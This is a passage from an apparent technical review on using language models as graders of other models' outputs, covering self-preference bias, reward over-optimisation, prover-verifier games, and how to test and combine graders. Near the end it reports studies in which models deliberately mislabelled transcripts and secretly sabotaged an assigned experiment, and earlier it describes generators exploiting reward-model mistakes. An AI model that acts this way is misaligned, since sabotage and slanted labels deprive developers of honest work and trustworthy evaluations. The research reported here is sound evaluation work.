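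The models preferred model-written text in general more than their own in particular. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) estimated that a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than the tastes of all five models would predict, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question, as he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the analysis uses the original study's public counts. It suggests that, in style, moving a grader from one model's text to another's is a smaller change than moving it to a person's.

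Job applications gave a stronger result. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) collected 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were in wide use. Each model wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé, within a set range of lengths, and then chose between its summary and the person's. After statistical controls for wording, tone and content, the five larger models favoured their own version by 67 to 82 points. A bias of 82 points means choosing the model's summary 91% of the time and the person's 9%.

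Those controls are only a rough substitute for quality, so Xu and colleagues also had 18 people compare summaries without knowing their source. The three models in this test chose their own summaries even when people had judged the human one better. The same test found no significant self-preference when the models compared their summaries with those of other models. Most models also preferred a human summary they had only polished over the original, though less strongly.

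Adding two small models to the panel and taking a majority vote cut GPT-4o's bias from 82 points to 30. Two judges voting at random would have cut it to 41, so most of the reduction requires no skill at recognising a good summary.

### Stories, reviews and essays

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) used people's ratings in a blind test to check whether human and model stories were equally good. People rated them about equally on nine of 11 qualities and preferred the model stories on the other two, authenticity and elaboration. A model judge's scores differed significantly on all 11 and strongly favoured the model stories.

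*LitReview Arena* (2026) compared human and AI drafts of literature reviews. The drafts differed in quality, and experts ranked the human ones first. But a Qwen judge gave the human drafts an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. With a gap that large, the human drafts would almost never beat GPT-5.2's. The judge did better on whether a draft covered the expected papers, where its scores had a 0.55 correlation with the experts' scores.

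Researchers who study essay marking have mostly tried to correct such errors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) weights a model's scores on seven qualities to match the ratings of five admissions officers, who each rated up to 100 essays, half of them probably human and half probably AI-written. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that ten or fewer human-marked essays are often enough to detect a model's bias on low-level traits, but that judgements about meaning need many more.

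A grader with no average error may still be unable to tell good essays from bad ones. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), DeepSeek v2 had little overall bias on university essays, but its marks barely correlated with the experts'.

### Code and proofs

Tests can show whether code is correct without human judges. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) prompted eight models to judge functions written by people and by the same eight models. All the human functions passed their tests, but GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, rejected 47% of those in Java. It rejected 28% of all correct Java functions, which implies that it rejected only about a fifth of the correct ones written by models.

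Authorship may not explain the whole difference. The human functions covered every problem, while the correct model functions covered only problems that a model had solved. Zhou and colleagues found that graders reject more right answers on hard problems, so part of the gap may come from difficulty. The judges are also old by current standards. The set contained no faulty human functions, so the study could measure *a* for human code but not the false acceptance rate, *f*.

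The evidence on proofs does not directly compare how well models grade human work and model work. On 292 model-written proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), GPT-5 gave the correct verdict 89.3% of the time, close to the 90.4% for people on a different set of proofs from the same collection. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 48 solutions into which people had inserted errors, marked from 0 to 7. Two experts agreed with each other better than any of the 20 models agreed with the expert marks. Because the two studies also differ in their problems, marking scales and the models they tested, they do not show whether human errors are harder for models to grade.

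### Why human work may be harder to grade

One likely cause is that judges tend to favour familiar text, and human text is less predictable to a model. Crupi and colleagues suggest this explains the rejected human code. They also rewrote functions that GPT-4 had correctly accepted, for example by renaming a variable or reordering independent lines, without changing what the code did. GPT-4 then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Its verdicts therefore depended on form as well as correctness, though the test doesn't separate the effect of predictability from other effects of the edits.

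Essays show a similar effect. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), informal or non-native phrasing lowered essay marks but barely changed maths marks. The maths result is weak evidence of fair grading, because the models gave nearly every maths answer close to full marks. A general preference for long answers cannot explain every case. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers preferred model-written papers, which were shorter than the human ones and had more varied vocabulary and longer words.

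People also make different mistakes from models. A student may misread the question or copy a number wrongly, while a model may write a fluent argument from a false premise. Some human mistakes could be easier for a grader to catch. We don't know whether graders catch human mistakes more or less often than model mistakes, because these studies mostly compared good human work with good model work or used errors that people had planted.

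A grader that is too strict with people can look safe while making comparisons between people and models very misleading. Suppose the maths grader from the worked example judges a person who is right 70% of the time, as the grader is. It accepts 20% of the person's wrong answers, the same share as for its own, but only 60% of the right ones, because the working looks unfamiliar. Precision falls only from 91% to 88%. But the grader accepts 48% of all answers instead of 69%, and a correction based on the error rates for its own answers estimates the person's accuracy at 40% instead of 70%.

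None of these studies trained a grader only on its own outputs. The OpenHands critic was trained on other agents' runs, and the judges of product descriptions, résumés and code were models prompted to judge. A self-trained grader practises only on answers written by a model, so the answer key does not directly reward it for preferring model prose. But it also gets no practice in recognising a correct solution that a person has written in an unfamiliar way.

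## Outputs trained to score well with the grader

The grader's scores did not affect the outputs of most of the generators discussed so far, so their errors stayed the same however often it judged them. When a developer keeps the highest-scoring of many outputs, or trains the generator to score higher, the outputs move towards whatever the grader rewards, including what it rewards by mistake.

The average error rate is a poor measure of the risk in this case. Suppose one in 1,000 of the maths grader's own solutions contains an error that makes the solution score higher than any correct one. Someone who checks a small random sample probably won't see such an error. But if the company draws n solutions to a problem and keeps the one with the highest score, the probability that it keeps one with such an error is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 1.6% for 16 solutions, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Training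 can raise the probability further, because a generator that gets a high reward for this error can learn to make it every time.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Leike and colleagues reproduced an early example from Atari games. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's reward kept rising while its game score fell sharply. Nobody can correct the loopholes an agent finds in a frozen model, so Leike and colleagues recommended training the reward model alongside the agent.

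*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the same effect in language models. Because human judgements would have cost too much, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs from the generator, a version of GPT-3. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the generator against one of the small models while tracking the true reward.

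They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the generator writes n outputs and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the reward changes the generator itself. To measure how far either method moves the generator from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over outputs y from the optimised generator

Here π is the optimised generator's probability for an output and π₀ is the starting model's. For best-of-n selection, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of KL, the true reward followed these curves:

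best-of-n: true reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b·log d)

The starting model's true reward is zero, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The first term is the gain from optimising, and b sets how quickly exploiting the reward model's mistakes reduces that gain.

For best-of-n selection with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the slope of the curve, a − 2bd, reaches zero at d = a/(2b) = 2. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or choosing the best of about 147 outputs.

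| Outputs drawn | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The reward model's score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who saw only that score would get no warning. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain is entirely lost at about 2.7 times that distance. This peak is not directly comparable to the best-of-n peak, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and tested it at n = 60,000, where it still predicted the true reward well.

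They attribute the b term mainly to outputs drifting away from those the reward model had trained on. In that sense, b measures how badly the reward model fails to transfer to the optimised generator, which is effectively a new generator. The reward models were well matched to the original generator, since they shared its GPT-3 design and had trained on its outputs, yet they still failed once its outputs had drifted far enough.

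Larger reward models had a smaller b. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A penalty on KL had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early. A generator with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true reward at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues also calculated that retraining the reward model k times at equal distances would add b·d·log k to the true reward, assuming that a and b stay the same after each retraining. They did not test this assumption.

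Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they expected that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### What later work has changed

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to results from methods such as direct preference optimisation. With GPT-4's preferences as the true reward, the curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic in KL. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

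Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they proved that

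gain in true reward ≤ σ·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best of N normal variables lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so even perfect use of the data cannot gain more than about σ√(2 log(2pM)). A KL budget much larger than log(pM) therefore cannot add to the gain, but it leaves room to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

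Because of the logarithm in the rule, even a large increase in data adds little protection. If one response in 100 suits a prompt, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 4.17σ, and ten times as many allow 4.69σ, only 12% more. Aouad and colleagues checked the rule with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true rewards and small Qwen3 models as the reward models. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The responses also came from a Qwen3 model, so the experiment did not test a reward model from one family against a generator from another.

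### Reward models with a different starting point

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared selection and training with the same generator, Tulu 3 8B. In most categories of their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four. They first had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 Tulu outputs on tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Reward models that scored higher on the benchmark made better choices (correlation 0.87).

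They then used 17 reward models to train Tulu by reinforcement learning. Tulu started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained by direct preference optimisation on similar data scored 60.3. Reward models built from Tulu's own training line raised it to about that level, almost regardless of whether they scored 50 or 68 on the benchmark. Those built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve it, even when their benchmark scores were among the highest. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not eliminate the difference between the two groups.

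Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model used for training should have the same lineage as the generator. Lineage here is narrower than model family. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have different lineages, even though they share a Llama base model and differ only in their later training.

The evidence is limited because all the training runs began from one model. The researchers also used only reward models with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), since mixing tokenizers is complicated, and this excluded reward models from most other families. Performance also dropped when the reward model and the generator were trained on different prompts, so their training prompts have to match as well as their lineage.

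This result seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that a verifier from a different model family than the generator is usually the most useful, but their generators' answers were fixed. A verifier that makes different mistakes from the generator catches more of the errors in existing answers, while a reward used for training must also stay accurate as the outputs change. Choosing the best of 16 outputs shifts a generator's output distribution by a KL divergence of only 1.84, and reinforcement learning can shift it much further.

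A reward model can also be accurate but still bad for training. Malik and colleagues point to earlier work showing that the spread of a reward model's scores matters as well as its accuracy. If it gives nearly the same score to everything this generator writes, the generator has little to learn from. Either explanation would fit the results, which show that Tulu did not improve but don't establish that it learned to exploit the reward model. The results are therefore not evidence that a model from another family is a poor monitor, and a good monitor may not make a good reward.

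### Graders that change with the generator

The safest course is to keep the grader's verdict out of the reward. Wu and Raghunathan did this by rewarding their generator only for correct final answers. When there is no answer key, developers have tried to keep the grader up to date instead.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model the generator's internal activations as well as its text. After each training step, they update the small part of the reward model that reads those activations and produces the score. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model compares chat answers, this raised the generator's win rate by 5.2% to 8.0% over ordinary reinforcement learning.

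The update needs no new labels because it relies on the reward model's own scores. From each group of responses to a request, it treats the highest-scored response as the better one and the lowest-scored as the worse. Without new labels, the update reinforces any mistake that put a response at the top, as happens when a model trains on its own verdicts. Like a probe, the updated part would need refitting before it could work on a different generator's activations.

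Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, do use an outside judge. Their critic and generator both start as Qwen3-8B, and they train the two in turn for three rounds on writing tasks:

1. The critic writes four critiques of a response, and the generator revises the response after reading each one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B judges whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the generator acted on it and whether the response got better. This score is the critic's reward.
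2. The generator revises its responses using the updated critic. A judge that does not see the critiques picks out the revisions that are better than the originals, and the generator trains to prefer them.

Alternating training raised the generator's score on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, from 72.33 to 76.72. Training the critic only once gave a score of 75.96. People preferred the alternating version on 36 of 50 prompts and the version with the critic trained once on 5.

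Kim and colleagues also tested whether a critic trained for one generator helps another. They trained three copies of the same critic, each on a different generator's responses, and used them all to help train Qwen3-8B.

| Critic | WritingBench score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for Llama 3.2 3B | 74.62 | 2.29 |
| Trained for Qwen3-4B | 75.08 | 2.75 |
| Trained for Qwen3-8B | 75.96 | 3.63 |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained | 75.41 | 3.08 |

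The mismatched critics achieved 63% and 76% of the matched critic's gain. These shares probably overstate how much of the training carried over, because an untrained Qwen3-8B critic might have produced some of the gain. Both mismatched critics also did worse than the much larger untrained one. The Llama model is both smaller and from another family, so the test cannot separate the effects of size and family. Every critic was tested on helping Qwen3-8B, so the test doesn't show whether a critic trained on Qwen3-8B's responses can help an unrelated model, which matters most for this subject.

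Alternating the generator's and critic's training keeps the critic's advice useful, but it doesn't make the judge harder to exploit. The generator never earns a reward for the critic's approval. Both models learn from the verdicts of fixed, prompted judges, so optimisation will exploit any mistakes those judges make. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, chose the same best critique as gpt-oss-120B for 89.5% of 200 prompts. This agreement suggests that the judge was accurate before optimisation, though models can share mistakes.

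Written criteria can change along with an agent too. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) rewrote a list of behavioural criteria as they improved the software around an agent, without training any model. With a Qwen3.5 model, their agent averaged 53.7% on unseen tasks, compared with 49.2% for the best rival method. They accepted a change to the software only if it raised performance on separate tasks, so a bad criterion could waste effort but could not get a change accepted by itself.

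### Practice against an opponent

Adversarial training goes further by looking for outputs that fool the grader and adding them, correctly labelled, to its training data. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, set this up as a game between GPT-4-family models on school maths problems with known answers. One model, the prover, learns to write solutions that the grader, called the verifier, will accept. It writes correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. At the start of each round, the researchers train the verifier afresh on solutions from earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.

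Over the rounds, a prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. This held even for provers trained separately and under different rewards, so the verifier had learned to resist more than one opponent. Larger verifiers resisted better. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier pretrained with about a hundredth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack still worked until round 4.

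In experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. They suspect that a prover very similar to the verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes, though they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, a grader that practises against a copy of itself faces an unusually strong opponent but may improve little from the practice.

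The game also gives no guarantee against other kinds of opponent. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness as rejecting every wrong solution from provers of the same class as the helpful one, and all their provers came from one model family. Some of the effect transferred to human judges. Over the rounds, people working under a time limit got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The second finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it suggests that some errors that fool a small model also fool people, and so might fool other graders.

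Practice against a copy could still help with a different generator if the copy produces errors that are rare in ordinary sampling. Only 20% of the maths grader's own errors are false premises, but a copy trained to get past it would concentrate on them, since the grader accepts 60% of false premises and 10% of slips. Suppose practice with an answer key cut that 60% to 20%. The false acceptance rate would fall from 20% to 12% on the grader's own answers, and from 50% to 18% on the other company's, where most errors are false premises. The improvement is larger for the other company's model because its usual errors happen to be the ones the copy would learn to make. If the copy could not produce that model's usual errors, the practice would not help.

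### Right on average, or never fooled

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separate two guarantees that a developer might want. Their verifiers check a proof step by step and reject it at the first faulty step. The weaker guarantee covers proofs from the source that supplied the training examples:

P( the verifier misjudges a random proof from that source ) ≤ ε

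The stronger one covers every possible proof of a problem:

P( for a random problem, some faulty proof passes or some reference proof fails ) ≤ ε

Each guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data. The weaker guarantee stops applying as soon as the generator responds to the verifier. If the verifier rejects the fourth step of a proof and the generator changes that step and tries again, the new proof no longer comes from the original source. The generator can repeat this until a proof passes, and that proof may still be wrong. The stronger guarantee still holds because it does not depend on where a proof came from. For the same reason, it would apply in full to another company's model, as long as the problems were of the same kind.

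The guarantees have very different costs. Suppose the developer is choosing among N candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect:

| Guarantee | Training data | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|
| Right on average | Proofs with the first faulty step marked | Grows with log N |
| No faulty proof passes, few correct proofs per problem | Every correct proof of each problem | Grows with log N |
| No faulty proof passes, many correct proofs per problem | One random correct proof of each problem | Can grow with N |

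(log N + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to find a verifier that is right on average. With a million candidates and ε and δ both at 1%, that is about 1,840 marked proofs. A verifier that is wrong more than 1% of the time would almost certainly misjudge at least one of them, so the developer can use any candidate that misjudges none.

The stronger guarantee needs the same number of problems if each has only a few correct proofs and the developer has them all. The developer can then treat every departure from those proofs as an error. This requires a limited set of possible steps, and the verifier will reject any valid proof missing from the developer's set.

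When a problem has many correct proofs and the developer sees only one, training a verifier can take an impractical number of examples. Suppose each of the million candidates rejects a different batch of proofs and accepts all the others, and exactly one batch is faulty. Each correct proof in the training data rules out at most one batch as the faulty one, so after 250,000 examples, at least 750,000 batches could still be the faulty one. A verifier that accepts at least half of the correct proofs must accept many of these batches without having seen a proof from them, and Balcan and colleagues proved that it will accept a faulty proof with probability at least one third.

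A cautious verifier can avoid this by accepting a proof only when every candidate verifier that fits the training data accepts it. This verifier never passes a faulty proof, because the perfect verifier is always among those candidates. But until it has seen enough examples, it may reject a large share of correct proofs. For some well-structured sets of candidates, the amount of data needed again grows with log N. Nobody knows whether the set of graders that a language model can learn has such a structure, or even includes a perfect verifier.

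## How to choose and test a grader for another model

No method yet guarantees that a language model will reject every wrong answer from every generator. A developer therefore has to choose a grader on incomplete evidence, then measure how often it fails on the outputs of the model it will check.

### Ability and independence

Suppose the company in the maths example wants to check the other company's model, which is right 70% of the time. Of the model's errors, 20% are slips and 80% are false premises. The company is considering two existing models as graders. One is a strong model from the generator's own family. It misses few slips but makes many of the same false assumptions. The other is a weaker model from an unrelated family. It misses more slips and rejects many right answers that it can't follow, but it shares fewer of the generator's assumptions.

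| | Strong, same family | Weaker, unrelated | Both must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 97% | 80% | 78% |
| Slips accepted | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| False premises accepted | 70% | 35% | 24.5% |
| False acceptance rate | 57% | 34% | 20% |
| Correct verdicts | 81% | 76% | 78% |
| Precision | 80% | 85% | 90% |

The strong grader gives more correct verdicts, but the answers it approves are less reliable. Of the wrong answers it accepts, 98% rest on false premises, and asking it again won't help if it makes the same assumption every time. The weaker grader's most common mistake is to reject a right answer, which mainly uses extra computation. With the weaker grader, the company needs an average of 1.5 answers for each approval, compared with 1.2 with the strong grader. On harder problems, though, the weaker grader would reject more right answers and miss more errors. The last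 column is calculated as if the two graders' verdicts were independent for each kind of answer. If they are, requiring both to accept gives the best precision but approves only 60% of all answers.

These rates are invented, but both effects occur in practice. Lu and colleagues found verifiers most useful on other families' answers, while Xiao and colleagues found that a more knowledgeable model could judge another model's answers better than that model could judge its own. A sensible procedure is to discard candidates that judge the task poorly, then choose the one whose mistakes least resemble the generator's. If the grader's scores will also train the generator, the *RewardBench 2* experiments suggest that a shared lineage may matter more than independence. Researchers in AI control, who plan for models that may deliberately work against their developers, face a similar choice between a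 weaker monitor that they trust and an untrusted one that is as capable as the model it monitors.

Models from different developers may have learned from the same data or from each other's outputs, so a company should measure independence and not infer it from the developer's name. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, offer a way to do this using only the models' answers:

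1. Give a group of models the same questions with known answers.
2. For each pair of models, estimate every question's difficulty from the share of the other models that got it wrong. Then estimate how likely each of the two is to fail at that difficulty.
3. Compare how often both fail with how often they would if their failures were independent, and give easy questions more weight.

The resulting index is

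index = average over questions of easiness × (both wrong − p₁p₂)

Each question adds easiness × (both wrong − p₁p₂) to the index. Easiness is the share of the other models that answered correctly, "both wrong" is 1 if both models in the pair failed and 0 otherwise, and p₁ and p₂ are the pair's estimated chances of failing. If 90% of the other models get a question right and each of the pair had a 10% chance of failing, a joint failure adds 0.9 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.89. If only 20% get it right and each had an 80% chance of failing, it adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.07. Joint failures on easy questions count for more because they suggest a common blind spot, while two models that both fail a hard question may just lack the ability. A companion index measures how often the two choose the same wrong option.

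Kuai and colleagues calculated the indices for 18 models on biology and psychology questions, then had three of the models judge answers to law and business questions. Judges tended to have lower precision on models whose failures they shared. The correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.06 when shared failure was measured by a plain correlation between the two models' errors. It was still 0.44 on MATH-500's competition problems. Part of the correlation may come from the generators' own weakness, which also lowers precision. The audit is therefore better for shortlisting graders than for predicting a grader's error rate.

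### Training data

A company that trains its own grader should use outputs from several generators if it can get them labeled. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues and by Shum and colleagues, mixed sources usually produced better graders, though the number of examples may explain part of the advantage. The OpenHands critic shows that a grader can fit one model too closely.

Variety in the mistakes a grader is trained on matters more than the number of models that made them. A maths grader trained on answers from ten models that all make arithmetic slips would learn little about false premises. If the company can use only its own model's outputs, training the grader against a copy of that model trained to fool it may add some variety. In either case, the company should keep some generators out of the training data entirely so that it can use them to test the grader.

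### Testing on generators the grader has not seen

Developers usually test a grader on new questions answered by the same model that produced its training data. A grader can score well on this test by learning patterns specific to that model. To test whether the grader works on other models, the developer has to exclude a whole model family from the training data, not just one model. With labelled outputs from five families, for example, the developer can train the grader on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each family has been the test set once.

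Suppose the false acceptance rates on the five held-out families are 8%, 10%, 12%, 15% and 45%. The average is 18%, but the rate on a sixth family could easily be as high as the worst of these. More questions for the same five families would make their rates more precise, but only more generators would make the rate on a sixth easier to predict. Even then, before deployment, the developer still needs labelled outputs from the model that the grader will check.

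The report on such a test should give *f* and *a* for each generator, and *f* for each type of error. A 2025 case shows what a single score can hide. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. In one test, OpenAI (2025) asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and an automatic grader scored how harmful the replies were. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out slightly less resistant than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

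OpenAI's staff then read many of the apparent failures and concluded that grader errors accounted for most of the gap. The grader misjudged replies from every model, but Claude's more often. It tended to mark a reply as harmful when the model declined by redirecting the user instead of refusing bluntly. One prompt asked how a landlord could politely turn away families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria such as credit history and told the landlord to apply them equally, and the grader counted this as a failure.

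These errors are false rejections of good outputs, so a test that measured only false acceptance would have missed them. OpenAI gives examples of the errors but no rates, so nobody can use the results to correct the scores. The larger gap between these four models and the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 remained clear despite the errors. A developer can therefore rely on an unchecked grader more for large differences between models than for small ones.

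The choice of test prompts can also favour one side. For another test in the exercise, OpenAI took prompts that people had found by trying to defeat particular models and ran them on the other models. OpenAI cautions that those other models may have weaknesses that these prompts don't expose. A set of known bad outputs from an old generator has the same limitation.

The test should also present outputs in the form and context the grader will see in use. If the grader will read 200-turn agent runs, testing it on short excerpts isn't enough, as Google found when its probes faced attacks inside very long inputs. If it will rate its own actions within the conversation where it took them, the test must present them that way too, because Khullar and colleagues found that this changes the ratings.

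The format also includes the apparent consequences of a verdict. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which models deliberately mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened afterwards. The researchers were looking for such failures, so the cases don't show how common they are. But a grader that labels accurately when nothing depends on the label could behave differently when the label determines, for example, whether a developer retrains another model.

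### How many wrong outputs the test needs

A grader that catches every wrong output in a small test may still miss many in use. If its true false acceptance rate is f, the chance that it misses none of n wrong outputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If the grader rejects all 150 wrong outputs in a test, the developer can claim a false acceptance rate below 2%. To make the same claim, the developer needs about 240 wrong outputs if the grader accepts one of them and about 310 if it accepts two. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 wrong outputs, and the grader must reject them all.

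The rule counts only wrong outputs, and the other company's model is wrong 30% of the time, so the company has to label about 500 of the model's answers to find 150 wrong ones. About 120 of those would be false premises and 30 would be slips. If the grader catches all 30 slips, that shows only that it misses fewer than about 10% of slips. If the model later makes more slips, the claim that the grader misses less than about 2% of errors overall may no longer hold.

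The outputs also have to be independent draws from the generator's ordinary work. Ten attempts at each of 15 problems give much less information than one attempt at each of 150 problems, because the same misunderstanding can recur in all ten. Trying many graders on the same test set also makes a perfect score weaker evidence. A grader that misses 2% of wrong outputs has a 5% chance of catching all 150 in a test set. If 20 such graders make their misses independently, the chance that at least one catches all 150 is about 63%. A developer who picks the grader with the best score needs a fresh test set to confirm the result.

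A small sample can't rule out rare behavior, as Lynch and colleagues' results show. In one scenario, an AI agent objects to an experiment it has been told to run at an AI company. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and GPT-5.5 read the transcripts and classified what each model had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while none of the other ten models did in their 20 runs.

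For each of those ten models, 20 clean runs are compatible with a true sabotage rate of up to about 14%. Pooling all 200 runs lowers the limit to 1.5%, but only for the ten models' average. A single model that sabotaged 10% of its runs would have a 12% chance of showing none in 20. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these rates and note that their error bars leave out mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.5, which was also one of the 12 models tested. A separate check of its verdicts, broken down by model, would show whether it missed more sabotage in some models' transcripts than in others'.

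### Recalibrating for the new generator

When the grader gives scores, a small labelled sample from the new generator can correct the probabilities attached to them. The sample should be random, with right and wrong outputs in their natural proportions, because a set with extra wrong outputs would make the grader too pessimistic. A common method fits two numbers, s and t:

new confidence = σ( s · L + t )

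L is the log-odds of the old confidence, and σ turns the result back into a probability. The number t raises or lowers every score, which helps when the new generator is right less often or its fluent style raises all its scores. The number s makes the scores more or less extreme. Fitting two numbers takes few labels. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, labels for 5% of a new dataset were enough to remove most of the calibration error.

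As long as s is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order of the outputs, so AUROC stays the same. An extreme version of the maths grader might give one high score to every right answer and every answer with a false premise, and a low score to every slip. Of its own answers, 70% are right and 6% contain false premises, so a high score means a 92% chance of being right. For the other company's model, the shares are 70% and 24%, so the chance is 74%. Recalibration replaces 92% with 74%, so the company knows how much to trust an approval. But no cut-off can separate the right answers from those with false premises, because they have the same score. The company would need to retrain the grader on examples of false premises, choose a different grader, or add one that can distinguish the two.

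### Several graders

Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose n graders have errors with the same variance v, and every pair of graders has an error correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

(v / n) · (1 + (n − 1)r)

For m independent graders it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of graders:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five graders with a correlation of r = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent graders. Adding more graders with the same correlation cannot raise this effective number above 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

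*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured r for several panels that chose the better of two responses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three models' forecasts for 568 questions with what happened.

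| Panel | Models or prompts | Error correlation r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

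The forecasting figure probably overstates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro's comparison figure, a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, comes from earlier research. The other panels don't have this weakness, because their errors are wrong verdicts.

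Choosing judges from different companies did not make them independent in Kohli's panel. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. The majority vote scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though a developer needs labelled data to know which judge is best. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

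A panel with a high effective number can still be inaccurate. On 400 pairs from a newer version of RewardBench, the majority vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93% of the time. The ten small judges had a larger effective number but scored 60%, with ties counted as wrong. The mixed panel of eleven scored 91.5%, so the extra independence didn't make up for the weaker members. On 300 pairs about safety, where the frontier models were not much better than the small ones, the mixed panel scored 71% and the three frontier models 68%. Independent graders are worth adding when they are about as accurate as the graders already on the panel.

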